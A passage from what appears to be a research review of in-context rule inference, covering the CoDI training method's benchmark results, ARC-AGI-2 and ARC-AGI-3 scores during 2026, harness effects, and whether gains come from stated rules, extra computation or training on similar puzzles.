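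where $\alpha$ is 0.7 if accuracy has improved and 0.3 if it has fallen. If accuracy rises from an average of 0.5 to 0.75 and the confidence is 0.8, then $g = 0.5$ and the reward is $\ln 6 \times 1.4 \approx 2.5$. The denominator adjusts for how hard the task is. The first copy writes eight strategies for each set of demonstrations, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The second copy's weights never change. Before this stage, the first copy learned the format from strategies that Gemini 3 Flash had written and that had led to correct answers.

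Wang and colleagues trained on tasks from BIG-Bench and tested on five benchmarks. These included BBH, a set of especially hard BIG-Bench tasks; MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems; StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts; and ReClor, a test of logical reading. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-4B.

| Benchmark | Untrained, demonstrations only | Untrained, rule first | Trained, demonstrations only | Trained, rule first |
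|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench, tasks in the training set | 29.3 | 30.0 | 41.3 | 64.7 |
| BIG-Bench, held-out tasks | 53.3 | 38.3 | 55.6 | 63.0 |
| BBH | 35.6 | 27.8 | 40.9 | 82.2 |
| MATH-500 | 63.1 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 76.2 |
| StrategyQA | 70.0 | 64.2 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| ReClor | 83.6 | 81.2 | 85.8 | 86.6 |

On the held-out tasks, writing a rule first lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 15 points but raised the trained model's by 7.4. It also lowered accuracy for stronger models without this training, by 5 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 12 for GPT-5. These drops agree with Zheng and colleagues' results, although they may come partly from withholding the demonstrations from the copy of the model that answers.

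The large gain on BBH is weaker evidence about new tasks than it seems, because several BBH tasks, including Navigate, word sorting and Boolean expressions, are also on the list of training tasks, though with different test items. In one comparison, the paper also presents five task types as out of distribution, but four of them are on the training list. The clearest evidence about new tasks is therefore the gain on those held out of CoDI's training, from 53.3% to 63.0%. Qwen3-4B may well have seen even these tasks before, since BIG-Bench has been public for years, and it scored higher on them than on the training tasks from the start.

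The gain on held-out tasks was similar for Gemma-3-4B (45.0% to 55.7%) but smaller for Llama-3.1-8B (44.3% to 48.3%). On MATH-500 and StrategyQA, the trained Llama model did better without the rule step.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the rules depend on single examples. They removed one of the three demonstrations and measured how much the written rule's meaning changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average change fell from 0.325 before training to 0.087 afterwards. They take this as evidence that the trained model draws on all the demonstrations together. But the rules would be just as stable if the model recognised the task from any one demonstration and wrote out a strategy it had learned in training. Task selection of this kind is a serious alternative because seven of the ten task types in this test were training tasks.

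### Current scores on the ARC puzzles

ARC requires a new rule for every puzzle, so it is a better test of rule inference than most of BIG-Bench. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the best model solved about 17% of the original puzzles. Systems have since done far better, even on the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on its private test set. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% in the 2026 results, published on 4 December, and that four teams passed 85%. The systems ran offline on tasks the organisers had kept hidden, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

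*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four graphics processors and a twelve-hour limit. It runs an open language model as several independent agents. Each agent writes and tests programs that turn the input grids into the output grids, and a further step inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers.

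A program is a stated rule that a computer can check. An agent can run it on the demonstrations and discard it if any output is wrong. Llama-3.1-405B had no way to make this check. The check removes rules that contradict the demonstrations, but passing it doesn't prove that a rule is right. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the competition, had already singled out such "refinement loops" as the main development of the previous year.

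Unlike earlier versions, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, provides no demonstrations. Its simple games come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. This is in-context learning only in the broader sense. Chollet (2026), who created ARC, reports that people can solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% at release.

Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The table shows how scores changed during 2026, in per cent.

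| Reported in | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July score from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal.

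In May, a common failure was for models to work out what a single action did but misunderstand the game as a whole. By September, GPT-6 Astra was keeping notes on objects, rules and plans in its own compact notation, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". With the provider adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

Some agents test their rules before they act. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Retrodict, which must show that a proposed rule reproduces everything it has recorded so far before it makes another move. Another agent, Tycho, can build a program that simulates the game and test it against what has happened. Tycho scored 100% in July, but this was on the public demonstration games, which its developers could study in advance.

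### A correct rule, more computation or more training

A model that does better after stating a rule may have improved because of the rule, the extra computation involved in writing it, or earlier training on similar puzzles. Zheng and colleagues' filler test checks the effect of computation most directly, because it adds tokens without adding a rule. The extra tokens lowered accuracy, so length alone doesn't help. But the filler was a recited sonnet, which isn't much like working through a problem, so the test doesn't show what the same number of useful steps would do.

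GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort are more informative about computation in current models. With the standard harness, it scored from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. The maximum setting cost the least, about $26,000 compared with nearly $50,000 with reasoning turned off, so the better score didn't come from spending more overall. With the provider adapter, the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off.

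Keeping earlier work therefore mattered much more than reasoning longer about each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6. The model is the same in both harnesses, so training can't explain the gap between them. We can't tell whether the preserved reasoning contains rules that the model left out of its notes or just helps the model keep track of where things are, because nobody outside OpenAI can read it.

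CoDI's four conditions separate the effect of training from the effect of the rule step. On held-out tasks, training alone added 2.2 points, which may be chance, and the rule step added another 7.4. The rule step also adds computation, but that is not enough by itself, because the untrained model used the same two steps and did much worse.

Wang and colleagues came closest to isolating the rule when they kept the answering copy fixed and changed only which model wrote the strategies. Accuracy on held-out tasks was 12% with strategies from an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model, 57% with those from an untrained 32-billion-parameter model, and 62% with those from the trained 4-billion-parameter model. The content of the strategy clearly matters, but the rule may not be the reason, because the steps also specify the format of the answer. Accuracy fell to 2.7% without those steps, but a model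 that understood the task and answered in the wrong format would also have failed. Giving the answering copy a wrong rule of the same length, with the right format, would separate the effect of the rule from that of the format.

Training on similar puzzles is the hardest of the three to rule out for commercial models. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis of 2025, reports that models used ARC's colour scheme correctly without being told about it. This suggests that they had seen ARC puzzles in training. It doesn't show that they had memorised the hidden puzzles, but a model trained on thousands of such grids is much better at choosing which rules to try.

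Two small systems solve ARC puzzles without a large language model, one by training and the other by searching for rules. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles, including the demonstrations of the test puzzles. It solved 44% of the original ARC and 7% of ARC-AGI-2 without producing an explicit rule. Training on the test demonstrations changes its weights, so this isn't in-context learning. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, searched for explicit programs without a neural network. Their system solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using only about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Case and Danger built in the pattern detectors it uses, which supply some of what a neural network would learn from training. When they combined the system with the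 winning neural entry from 2025, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.
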